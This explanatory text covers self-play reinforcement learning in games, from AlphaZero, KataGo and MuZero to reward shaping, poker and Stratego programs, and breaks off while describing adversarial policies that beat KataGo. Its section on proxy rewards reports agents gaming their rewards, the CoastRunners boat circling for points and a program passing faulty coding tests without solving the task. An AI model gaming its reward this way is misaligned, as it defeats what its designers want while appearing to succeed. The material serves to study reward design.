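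AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and no knowledge of strategy, but a rulebook alone would not have been enough for it to learn. It also had a perfect simulator of the game, which could continue from any position the search examined, and enough computing power to use the simulator billions of times.

### AlphaZero: chess and shogi

AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can reuse captured pieces as their own. Because chess and shogi can end in draws, its value output predicts the expected result, not just the chance of winning. It also stopped using the board's eightfold symmetry, because pawns move in only one direction. It trained a single network continuously, and the network no longer had to beat an earlier version before it could generate games.

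Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games. It was this fast because the games ran on 5,000 TPUs at once, and would have taken about five years on one chip. Go took 13 days in the later version of the work, equivalent to about 178 years on one chip if every chip ran throughout, though one published estimate is only 41.

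The terms of the first match against Stockfish drew criticism. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves and spend it on hard ones. It also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which is little for a program running 64 searches in parallel. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported a longer match in 2018 with different terms:

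| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute for every move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Processing for Stockfish | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's wins | 28 | 155 |
| Draws | 72 | 839 |
| AlphaZero's losses | 0 | 6 |

If a draw counts as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and about 57% in the second. On the Elo scale, its lead fell from about 100 points to about 50. So the critics were probably right that the original terms had exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage, but it did not disappear. AlphaZero also won further matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong book of prepared openings.

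The hardware remained hard to compare. AlphaZero used four TPUs and 44 processor cores, and Stockfish could not use TPUs. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but did far more computation for each one. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of the thinking time.

AlphaZero's search method also helps explain how it could compete while examining so few positions. Stockfish uses *alpha-beta search*, which values a position by its single best line, like the look-ahead in Samuel's checkers program, so one large error can decide the move. Silver and colleagues suggested that Monte Carlo tree search suits neural networks better because it averages their errors over many positions.

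AlphaZero's other results were clearer. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion. In Go, it won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, even though it trained without the extra examples that AlphaGo Zero had gained from the board's symmetry.

### KataGo: the same method for much less computing

Wu (2019) showed in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that much of this computing was unnecessary. The open-source program KataGo also started from random play and learned from 4.2 million games against itself. It trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, or about 1.4 processor-years, and became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had used about 74 processor-years.

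Wu tested the main changes by removing them one at a time in training runs of about two days. The last column shows how much longer training took to reach the same strength without each one:

| Removed from KataGo | Elo (full version: 1,329) | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the length of searches | 1,242 | 1.37× |
| Forced exploration with corrected targets | 1,276 | 1.25× |
| Sharing information across the board | 1,153 | 1.60× |
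| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30× |
| Predicting territory and score | 1,139 | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55× |

*Varying the length of searches* eases a conflict between training the network's two outputs. The value output gets only one noisy result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The move output needs long searches, because the results of a short search rarely differ enough from the network's own output to be useful for training. KataGo at first used 600 simulations on a random quarter of its turns and 100 on the others, and trained only on the positions with long searches. This averaged 225 simulations per turn, so the same amount of computing produced about 2.7 times as many games as using 600 simulations on every turn.

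*Forced exploration* makes the search give unusual moves a minimum number of visits. Most of these moves are bad, but AlphaZero's training method would still teach the network to imitate the extra visits. KataGo removes those visits from the training target unless the move turned out to be good.

KataGo's largest gain came from predicting territory and score. Suppose a player loses because it misjudged one corner of the board. The final result doesn't show which area caused the loss, so a network trained only on results has to work it out over many games. KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, and the errors in that prediction are concentrated in the misjudged corner. Wu suggested that this makes credit assignment easier, and proposed the same approach for any result made up of smaller events.

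The Go-specific inputs include information about ladders, which AlphaGo Zero had been slow to learn. This human knowledge was still useful, but most of the improvement came from elsewhere. The factors in the table multiply to a speed-up of about nine times, but KataGo was about 50 times more efficient than ELF OpenGo overall. Wu thought the short tests underestimated changes whose benefits grew later in training. Some of the remaining gap probably came from differences in software and infrastructure, which he didn't have the resources to test.

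Some evidence suggests that KataGo's general techniques also work in other programs. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) tested two of them, varied search lengths and forced exploration, in Go-Exploit, a different modification of AlphaZero. Each made Go-Exploit learn more efficiently, although the researchers did not consider the result definitive.

### MuZero: searching without the rules

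AlphaZero's search needed the rules to work out what each move would lead to. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned its own way of predicting this. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divided the network into three parts:

- The *representation* function turns the recent positions into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
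- The *dynamics* function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The *prediction* function estimates the best moves and the value from a hidden state, like AlphaZero's network.

MuZero searches by applying the dynamics function repeatedly. To train the network, the program takes a position from a finished game and feeds in the five moves that followed. At each step, it compares the network's predictions with the search probabilities and the result from the real game. The hidden state only has to contain enough information to predict the moves, the value and the reward, so it doesn't have to describe the board.

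MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its model of Go still worked in searches about 100 times longer than those used in training. MuZero also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, but longer searches helped much less there than in Go, perhaps because the model was less accurate. It scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that requires a long series of correct actions to reach the first reward.

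Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as having no knowledge of the game rules. In board games, it still received:

- the list of legal moves in the current position, at the start of every search;
- a working game that carried out its chosen moves, showed it the new position, and reported the end and the result;
- the board as a grid, with the last eight positions in Go and shogi and the last 100 in chess, so that it could predict draws;
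- a fixed way of describing moves, which in chess consisted of the starting square, the destination and any promotion;
- the assumption that the only reward comes at the end of the game, without discounting.

Deeper in the search, MuZero wasn't given the legal moves or any signal that the game was over. It learned not to suggest illegal moves because they never appeared in its training games. The claim is therefore true of MuZero's planning but not of its training as a whole, since the real rules still governed every game it learned from. The advance is that MuZero no longer needed a simulator to work out what would happen after moves it hadn't played. This matters for tasks where a system can act and observe the consequences but can't go back and try something else.

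### Self-play engines in 2026

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that began in 2018, was the clearest independent test of AlphaZero's approach in chess. Volunteers generated the training games on their own computers, and by June 2025 the program had played over 2.5 billion games against itself. It beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and won another final against it in 2020.

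Later in 2020, Stockfish replaced much of its hand-made evaluation with a small, fast neural network while keeping its alpha-beta search. It has won every championship final against Leela since then. In one 2025 final, it won 35 games, lost 18 and drew 47. Leela finished third in the 2026 season. Leela has moved away from pure self-play. By late 2024, most of its networks were learning by supervised training on games from earlier self-play runs. These networks reportedly reach grandmaster strength evaluating only one position per move.

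The Go program KataGo is still in active development, with a new release in August 2026. Volunteers supply the computing power for its training. Professional players, including South Korea's national team, use it to study, although specially trained opponents have beaten it.

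## Why is a win or a loss a good training signal?

A win or a loss is a good training signal in chess and Go because it measures exactly what the designers want, and a program can collect millions of results without anyone judging them. However, each result carries at most one bit of information, which is very little for a game of 200 moves.

### What board games offer a learner

The goal of a board game is to win, so a designer can reward a program directly for achieving that goal. A policy that earns more reward against the same opponents is therefore a better player.

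The rules also determine the exact result of a game, and a short piece of code can apply them to recognise checkmate or count the territory on a Go board. AlphaGo Zero's training results were slightly less accurate because, to save computing, it resigned games that it rated as clearly lost. Silver and colleagues made it play out 10% of its games to measure how often it would have resigned a game it could have won, and kept that share below 5%. A small fraction of its training results were therefore probably wrong. The program also trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring but played its evaluation games under Chinese rules, so its training goal differed slightly from the test.

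Both players see the whole position, so its value doesn't depend on anything hidden. In a card game, the same visible cards can be winning or losing depending on what the opponent holds, so a network given only the visible cards can at best learn the average outcome. Silver and colleagues consider their method most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information.

A program can also return to any position and try a different move, as AlphaGo Zero's search does before every move it plays. This gives it direct evidence about the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened if it had played differently. A person who loses a tournament game can only guess at this or analyse it afterwards.

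Games are short, and computers can play many of them at once. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games per second for three days. This speed makes the noise in single results a much less serious problem. As calculated earlier, telling apart two moves whose chances of winning differ by one percentage point takes about 20,000 games with each. AlphaGo Zero could play all these games in about 35 minutes, while one person would need a lifetime.

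Self-play gives the program an opponent of equal strength. Neither side can be sure of winning, so the result stays hard to predict however strong the program becomes.

### How much information a result carries

A result carries more information the harder it is to predict. If a program wins with probability *p*, and there are no draws, the average information per game is:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

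| Chance of winning | Average information per game | Games needed for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 100 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.81 bits | about 123 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | about 213 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits | about 1,240 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 bits | about 8,770 |

If a program has a 1 in 100 chance of winning, a win carries 6.6 bits of information, but each loss carries only about 0.015 bits. Nearly all its games only confirm that it is weaker than its opponent. A program that wins 99% of its games learns just as little from the average result.

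Any fixed opponent would have made AlphaGo Zero's results predictable at some point in training. At first, AlphaGo Zero would have lost every game to a strong program. By the end, its Elo rating was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's. Taken literally, that gap means AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 4,000, so each result would provide about 0.003 bits of information on average.

An equal opponent also provides the graded sequence of problems that Minsky called for. He thought a machine might be able to select such a sequence for itself, perhaps if its designers made its abilities mature slowly. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, so the problems get harder without anyone having to design the sequence.

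These figures are upper limits. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) makes the same calculation for pass/fail tasks and cautions that a system may learn much less than the maximum. The result of a coin toss, for instance, carries one full bit of information, but a system can't learn anything about strategy from it.

Suppose a program knows that one of the two moves in the earlier example wins 55% of the time and the other 45%, but not which is which. Playing one game with either move gives it, on average, only 0.007 bits of information about which is better. The rest of the one bit in the result reflects everything else that happened in the game. An even match therefore makes learning possible, but the program still needs a way to learn from results that are mostly noise.

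### Answering Newell's doubt

Computers can now play far more games, which partly answers Newell's doubt that results alone held enough information for learning. Samuel reported series of 28 games between the two versions of his checkers program, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its first run. Before AlphaGo Zero, Pollack and Blair's backgammon program had learned decent play from results alone.

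The results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million self-play games contain at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. AlphaGo Zero used this information efficiently because its value function evaluates every position with the same network weights, so a correction after one game also changes the estimates for similar positions that the program has never seen. A table with a separate entry for each position would be nearly useless in Go, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before.

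All positions in a game get the same result as their label, with the sign switched according to whose turn it is, so 200 positions from one game are much weaker evidence than 200 positions from different games. A network trained too often on the same games can memorise who won them. When Silver and colleagues trained a network on a fixed collection of human games, they gave the value error only a hundredth of its usual weight, partly to prevent this.

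"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" gave the game result full weight in self-play training. The first run used about 1.4 billion training positions. If its games averaged 200 moves, each position came up only about one and a half times on average. The constant supply of new games probably did much to prevent memorisation.

Like Samuel's checkers program, AlphaGo Zero learns something at every move, in its case from the probabilities its search recommends. Naming one of the 362 possible moves in Go takes up to 8.5 bits, so the recommendations for 200 moves contain up to about 1,700 bits, compared with one bit for the result.

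The two kinds of information differ because the search calculates its recommendations from the rules and the network's current estimates. It adds no new facts about Go, since the rules already determine the value of every position. The search does a small part of the calculation needed to find those values, and the network is trained on the results so the program doesn't have to repeat it. On this reading, Newell was right that each game must yield more than its result, but much of the additional information can come from computation.

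This answer rests partly on measurements of the number of games, the strength of the finished programs, and the Elo gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without search. Wu's test of KataGo without its predictions of territory and score comes closest to measuring the benefit of a signal richer than a win or a loss.

The idea that many games, shared values and search targets together make up for getting only one bit per game is an interpretation. The comparisons Silver and colleagues made with human data and older network designs don't separate the three effects. The researchers also mention two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that learned from self-play by temporal differences and reached only a weak amateur level. This suggests that self-play and a value function were not enough at that scale. But RLGO evaluated positions with a simple weighted sum of small stone patterns, so its weakness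 may have come more from its value function than from the lack of search targets.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how relevant they are. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay about language models, argues that a few bits can help a lot if they are all about the goal. Learning to predict every word of a text provides far more information, but much of it has little to do with any particular task.

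The essay adds that a program starting from scratch must learn everything it needs through reinforcement learning, which would explain why game-playing programs needed so much practice. This explanation fits programs that learn only from rewards better than AlphaZero, which also learned from search targets. The argument also depends on the reward measuring the right thing.

### When the score is only a proxy

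A *proxy reward* is a measurable score that stands in for what the designer wants. Designers often choose one because it gives more frequent or more detailed feedback. In Go, for example, the margin of victory contains more information than the result alone. But suppose a program can choose between a safe move that always wins by one point and a gamble that wins by 30 points 60% of the time and loses by 20 points otherwise. The average margin is +1 for the safe move and 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = +10 for the gamble. A program rewarded for the margin would gamble, and its chance of winning would fall from 100% to 60%. (It could safely learn to *predict* the margin, as long as it still chose its moves to win.)

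OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and had included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

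The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

CoastRunners had most of the other advantages of a board game. The score was computed exactly and automatically, and the agent could play as often as it needed. Credit assignment also worked, since the agent learned which actions earned points. The failure came from the choice of reward, so with more games or a better learning algorithm, the agent would only have circled more efficiently. Similarly, in coding tasks, a program can pass a faulty set of tests without solving the problem.

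Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe a related problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. According to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

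The bicycle agent had a clear final goal, and the extra rewards were meant only to help it get there. This technique is known as *reward shaping*. OpenAI later used it in its Dota 2 program too, because a result at the end of a long game is hard to learn from.

### Shaping without changing the goal

Klassen uses a small example to show what went wrong with the bicycle. An agent starts three steps from the last position before the goal. It loses 1 point for each step forward or back, except for the final move to the goal, which earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for every step forward. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the agent can collect points forever by stepping forward and back without reaching the goal.

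The solution is to take the 3 points away again when the agent steps back:

| Reward | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back | Directly to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| With a bonus for progress | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| With a matching penalty | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this solution in 1999. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), the *potential*, which should be higher for more promising states. Whenever the agent moves from *s* to the next state *s′*, it receives an additional reward:

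F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that every optimal policy for the shaped task is also optimal for the original task, and vice versa. The potential can be any function of the state, even a very inaccurate one. (The theorem requires some standard technical conditions, and without discounting, the potential must be zero once the episode is over.)

The proof depends on the added rewards cancelling. Without discounting, the additional rewards over an episode of three steps are:

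[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The same happens in longer episodes, and with discounting the total after *T* steps is γ^T · Φ(s(T)) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent can't change because it depends only on where the episode started.

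The same calculation works from any later state. Shaping lowers the expected return of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between the actions stay the same. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that advantages therefore stay the same too. The reduction is Φ(s) under every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped task is equally close to optimal for the original one.

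In chess, a designer could set the potential to 0.1 times the program's material lead, measured in pawns. Winning a queen, worth nine pawns, would then earn an immediate reward of 0.9. If the program kept that lead until the end of the game, it would lose the 0.9 when the potential returned to zero. The program would get early feedback about material, but a game in which it won the queen and was then checkmated would still have a total return of −1. If the potential didn't return to zero, the program would keep the reward for material and might give up some chances of winning to get it.

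Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. As *Reward Shaping* explains, potential-based rewards are the only additional rewards that always preserve the set of optimal policies, under an assumption about which transitions between states are possible. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer can't be sure without knowing something about that task.

### What the theorem leaves open

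The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows this by comparing two agents that each learn a table with a value for each action in each state. One receives potential-based rewards. The other receives only the original reward, but its table starts with the potential added to each value. Given the same experience, the two make the same corrections, and with most common ways of choosing actions they also behave identically.

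Shaping in this setting therefore gives the agent an initial guess at the values, and a bad guess can slow it down. If the initial values are too low, the time the agent needs to find the goal once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high, the agent tries unfamiliar actions more readily, and in tasks without randomness the time grows only polynomially.

The best potential would be the value function of the optimal policy. The shaped reward, r + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s), would then be the temporal-difference error calculated with perfect estimates. On average it would be zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so the agent would learn of each mistake almost immediately. But if the designer already knew this function, there would be little need to train the agent. In practice, the designer has to estimate it.

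Klassen describes a test in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The agent loses 1 point per step, and it moves in the direction it chose 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Ng, Harada and Russell estimated that a step towards the goal made about 0.8 squares of progress, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square eight squares from the goal would have a potential of −10. This is easy to estimate on a grid, but a designer who could estimate the value of a Go position this well would already have a strong Go program.

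Shaping also can't correct a mistake in the original reward. In OpenAI's account of CoastRunners, the agent's reward was the game score, so if potential-based rewards had been added, circling in the lagoon would still have been a better policy than racing. DeepMind (2020) instead describes the points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and therefore changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. That description fits if the original reward is for finishing the race and the points are an addition to it.

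## When does self-play fall short?

Self-play can fall short even when the reward is exactly right, because a program that only plays itself learns only about opponents like itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, there is a policy that can't lose on average to anyone, but training may not find it. In a game that needs cooperation, a program can play almost perfectly with copies of itself but badly with everyone else.

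### The policy that no opponent can beat

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each option equally likely.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium policy will at least break even on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players swap sides between games. This guarantee holds however the policy was obtained, so two players who learn different equilibrium policies separately both still have it when they play each other.

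*Exploitability* measures how far a policy is from this ideal. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25 per round. No other reply does better, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0.

Self-play therefore has a sound goal in these games. A program that kept looking for policies that beat its own until none existed would have reached an equilibrium.

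The equilibrium guarantee only limits losses. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium policy only breaks even on average, while always playing paper would win every round. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program designed to win more from weak players. It trains against past versions of itself, strong opponents, and deliberately flawed ones.

### How self-play can go in circles

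Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by repeatedly finding the best reply to its latest policy. If it starts with rock, it learns to play paper, then scissors, and returns to rock on the third step. Every one of these policies has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, but the program seems to be improving quickly because each new policy always beats the previous one.

This happens because rock-paper-scissors is *non-transitive*. In a *transitive* game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, so a program that always beats its previous version must be getting stronger. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that self-play produces steadily stronger programs when a game is approximately transitive. When the game isn't, beating the latest version may be the wrong objective.

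In chess and Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, a perfect player would never need to choose at random. But no program plays either game perfectly, and imperfect policies can still form cycles. One program might beat another only because it steers the game into positions that the other misjudges.

### Training against past versions

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, deals with cycles by finding the best reply to the average of all past policies, not just the latest. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts with rock replies with paper. The best reply to an even mixture of rock and paper is paper again. After the second paper, scissors is as good as paper. If the program switches whenever two options are equally good, it then plays scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on.

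| Rounds | Rock, paper and scissors so far | Exploitability of latest choice | Exploitability of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 4, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 34, 32, 33 | 1 | 0.01 |

The program's choices still cycle, but their average approaches the equilibrium. To benefit from this, the program must play the average, for example by picking one of its past policies at random before each game.

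In a large game, a program cannot calculate the exact best reply to a mixture of opponents, so it can only train a network against a *population* of saved versions and stop after a limited time. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that this fills the population with under-trained policies, and that enlarging the population takes more computation and brings diminishing returns.

Population training helps, but it doesn't guarantee an equilibrium in practice. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) compares several such methods in a two-player game. Almost all the resulting policies were harder to exploit than one from single-player training, but an opponent trained specifically to beat them eventually won more than half its games against every one.

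### The spinning-top hypothesis

AlphaZero did so well by playing only its current self, which is surprising if cycles are so common. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. It describes the possible strategies for a game as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everyone. It is widest at middling skill and narrows again towards perfect play.

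On this account, a program that starts at a high enough skill level encounters few cycles. Search and imitation of human games can each provide such a start. Without one, the program needs a population large enough to cover the different styles at its level.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Their proof uses very artificial players that spend the opening placing stones on their own halves of the board, in an order that encodes an identification number. Once both players have identified their opponent, they look up who is supposed to lose, and that player resigns. This allows any pattern of wins and losses, including enormous cycles. The proof shows that the spinning top is wide in the middle, but not that it narrows at higher skill levels.

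Evidence for the narrowing comes from experiments on nine real games. For most of them, the researchers created about 1,000 players using standard search algorithms with different search depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. They recorded how every player did against every other. Then they found the equilibrium mixture of these players, set aside the players in it as the strongest group, and repeated the process with the rest. In all nine games, the groups were largest at medium strength. Blotto, a game designed for theorists in which players divide troops among battlefields, didn't show this pattern.

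They also simulated learning in these games by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled among strategies. Almost all populations above a certain size reached the best strategies.

These results support the hypothesis for ordinary players but are weaker evidence for superhuman ones. The Go experiment used a 3×3 board, and the StarCraft players came from a single training system. The search algorithms also didn't target weaknesses in a particular opponent, so the samples probably didn't include strategies that are poor in general but beat one strong player.

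### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II was a harder test of population training. Two players build economies and armies in real time in this video game, and each sees only part of the map. A player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game involves thousands of steps. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play it.

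AlphaStar started by imitating human games, because self-play alone was unlikely to discover many useful strategies. For example, a program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of actions needed to build an air force and use it well. Imitation alone made AlphaStar better than 84% of ranked human players.

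Reinforcement learning then improved AlphaStar's imitation policy, but human games still guided the training. AlphaStar sometimes received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, and it was always penalized for moving too far from the imitation policy. During training, its value function also took the opponent's information as input, which made its estimates less noisy.

The opponents came from a *league* with three kinds of player:

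- **Main agents** were the players that DeepMind wanted to improve. They played against themselves and all past players in the league, and met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
- **Main exploiters** played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The exploiters had to find a strategy that worked, so that the main agents would learn to defend against it, but they didn't need to be good all-round players. The system reset them to the imitation policy from time to time so they would find new strategies. The league trained 12 agents at once for 44 days, using 32 TPUs for each, and saved almost 900 players.

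AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races. In smaller experiments, plain self-play also produced strong agents, but they were more likely to lose to their own past versions. The main agents in the full league got better at beating test opponents they had never trained against.

AlphaStar played people under an anonymous account, so opponents couldn't study it and try again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games measure its strength against typical opponents but not how easily a player could exploit it over repeated games.

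### Why hidden cards change the problem

The value of a position in chess depends only on what happens next, while in poker it also depends on what a player would have done with other cards.

Suppose player A holds a winning or a losing hand, with equal probability, and only A knows which. The pot contains one chip. A can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet another chip. If A bets, B can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. A always bets with the winning hand, but must decide how often to bluff by betting with the losing hand.

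| A bluffs with a losing hand | B's best reply | A's average with a winning hand | A's average with a losing hand | A's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half the time | Either (calls half the time) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always | Call | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

Bluffing makes the winning hand more valuable, because B can no longer fold safely. But if A bluffs every time, B always calls and A loses too much on the bluffs. The best policy is to bluff exactly half the time, which earns A 0.75 whether B calls or folds.

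A search like AlphaZero's has trouble with such a decision because it looks for the move with the highest value. At the equilibrium, betting and checking with a losing hand have the same value, so A can't work out how often to do each from the values alone. The frequencies matter because B will adjust to them. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the value of a decision depends on the policies the players used before it and on those they would have used with other hidden information.

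### Regret minimisation and poker

*Regret minimisation* is a way to learn these frequencies. After each round, the program calculates how much better each alternative would have done. It adds these *regrets* to a running total for each option, and in the next round it chooses options in proportion to their positive totals.

For example, a program plays rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have drawn, so the regret for not playing it is 1. Scissors would have won, so the regret for not playing it is 2. In the next round, the program plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If both players learn this way in a two-player zero-sum game, their average policies approach an equilibrium, as in fictitious play.

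*Counterfactual regret minimisation* extends this to games with many decisions. It keeps separate totals for every situation a player can recognise, such as holding a pair of kings after the opponent has raised. An action's regret is its advantage in that situation, weighted by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead there. The method assigns credit to each decision directly, by comparing it with the alternatives.

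Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used this approach in Libratus, which beat four top professionals in 2017 over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Libratus first computed a policy for a simplified version of the game, then worked out a more detailed one for the situations that came up in play. Their later program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019.

Pluribus lacked the theoretical guarantee that a two-player program can have. With three or more players, an equilibrium policy can lose if two opponents change their play together. If each player learns an equilibrium separately, their combined policies may also fail to form one. Pluribus shows that self-play can work well without the guarantee, at least in a game where players have little opportunity to cooperate.

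### Stratego

Poker hides much less information than Stratego. A Texas hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands, so a program can track the probability of each. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, far too many for the search methods used in poker.

DeepMind's DeepNash did not use search. It learned an approximate equilibrium through self-play and reached the level of human experts, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Its training method, Regularized Nash Dynamics, penalises the program for moving too far from a reference policy. The penalty damps the cycles so that training can settle, and the method then updates the reference and repeats. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024)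 reports that DeepNash reached third place among players on the Gravon games platform.

Ataraxos, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2025, was the first program to play Stratego at a superhuman level. It also learned by self-play from scratch, with a penalty that started strong and weakened during training. Policy changes became smaller as the penalty weakened.

Ataraxos also uses search. A separate network, trained on its self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples several likely arrangements, plays out its candidate moves in each, and estimates the results. It then uses these estimates to make one more small update to its policy, as it would in training, and draws its move from the updated probabilities rather than simply choosing the move with the best estimate. This keeps some of the randomness that hidden information requires.

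Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to study its play between games and knew it would not adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Training it cost only a few thousand dollars.

Because Niemeijer could adapt, this is a better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous games. But 20 games are few compared with the millions a program could play to look for weaknesses.

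Plain self-play can also produce a very strong player in games with hidden information, even though hidden information makes cycling a risk. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for a strategy game in which players see only part of the map. It learned from wins and losses by a policy gradient method, without a league. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights.

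### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go has no hidden information, and KataGo, trained through self-play, was far stronger than any human. To test whether self-play had solved the game for practical purposes, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary learned much as AlphaZero did, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights. As the adversary's win rate improved, it moved from early, weak versions of KataGo to stronger ones that used more and more search.

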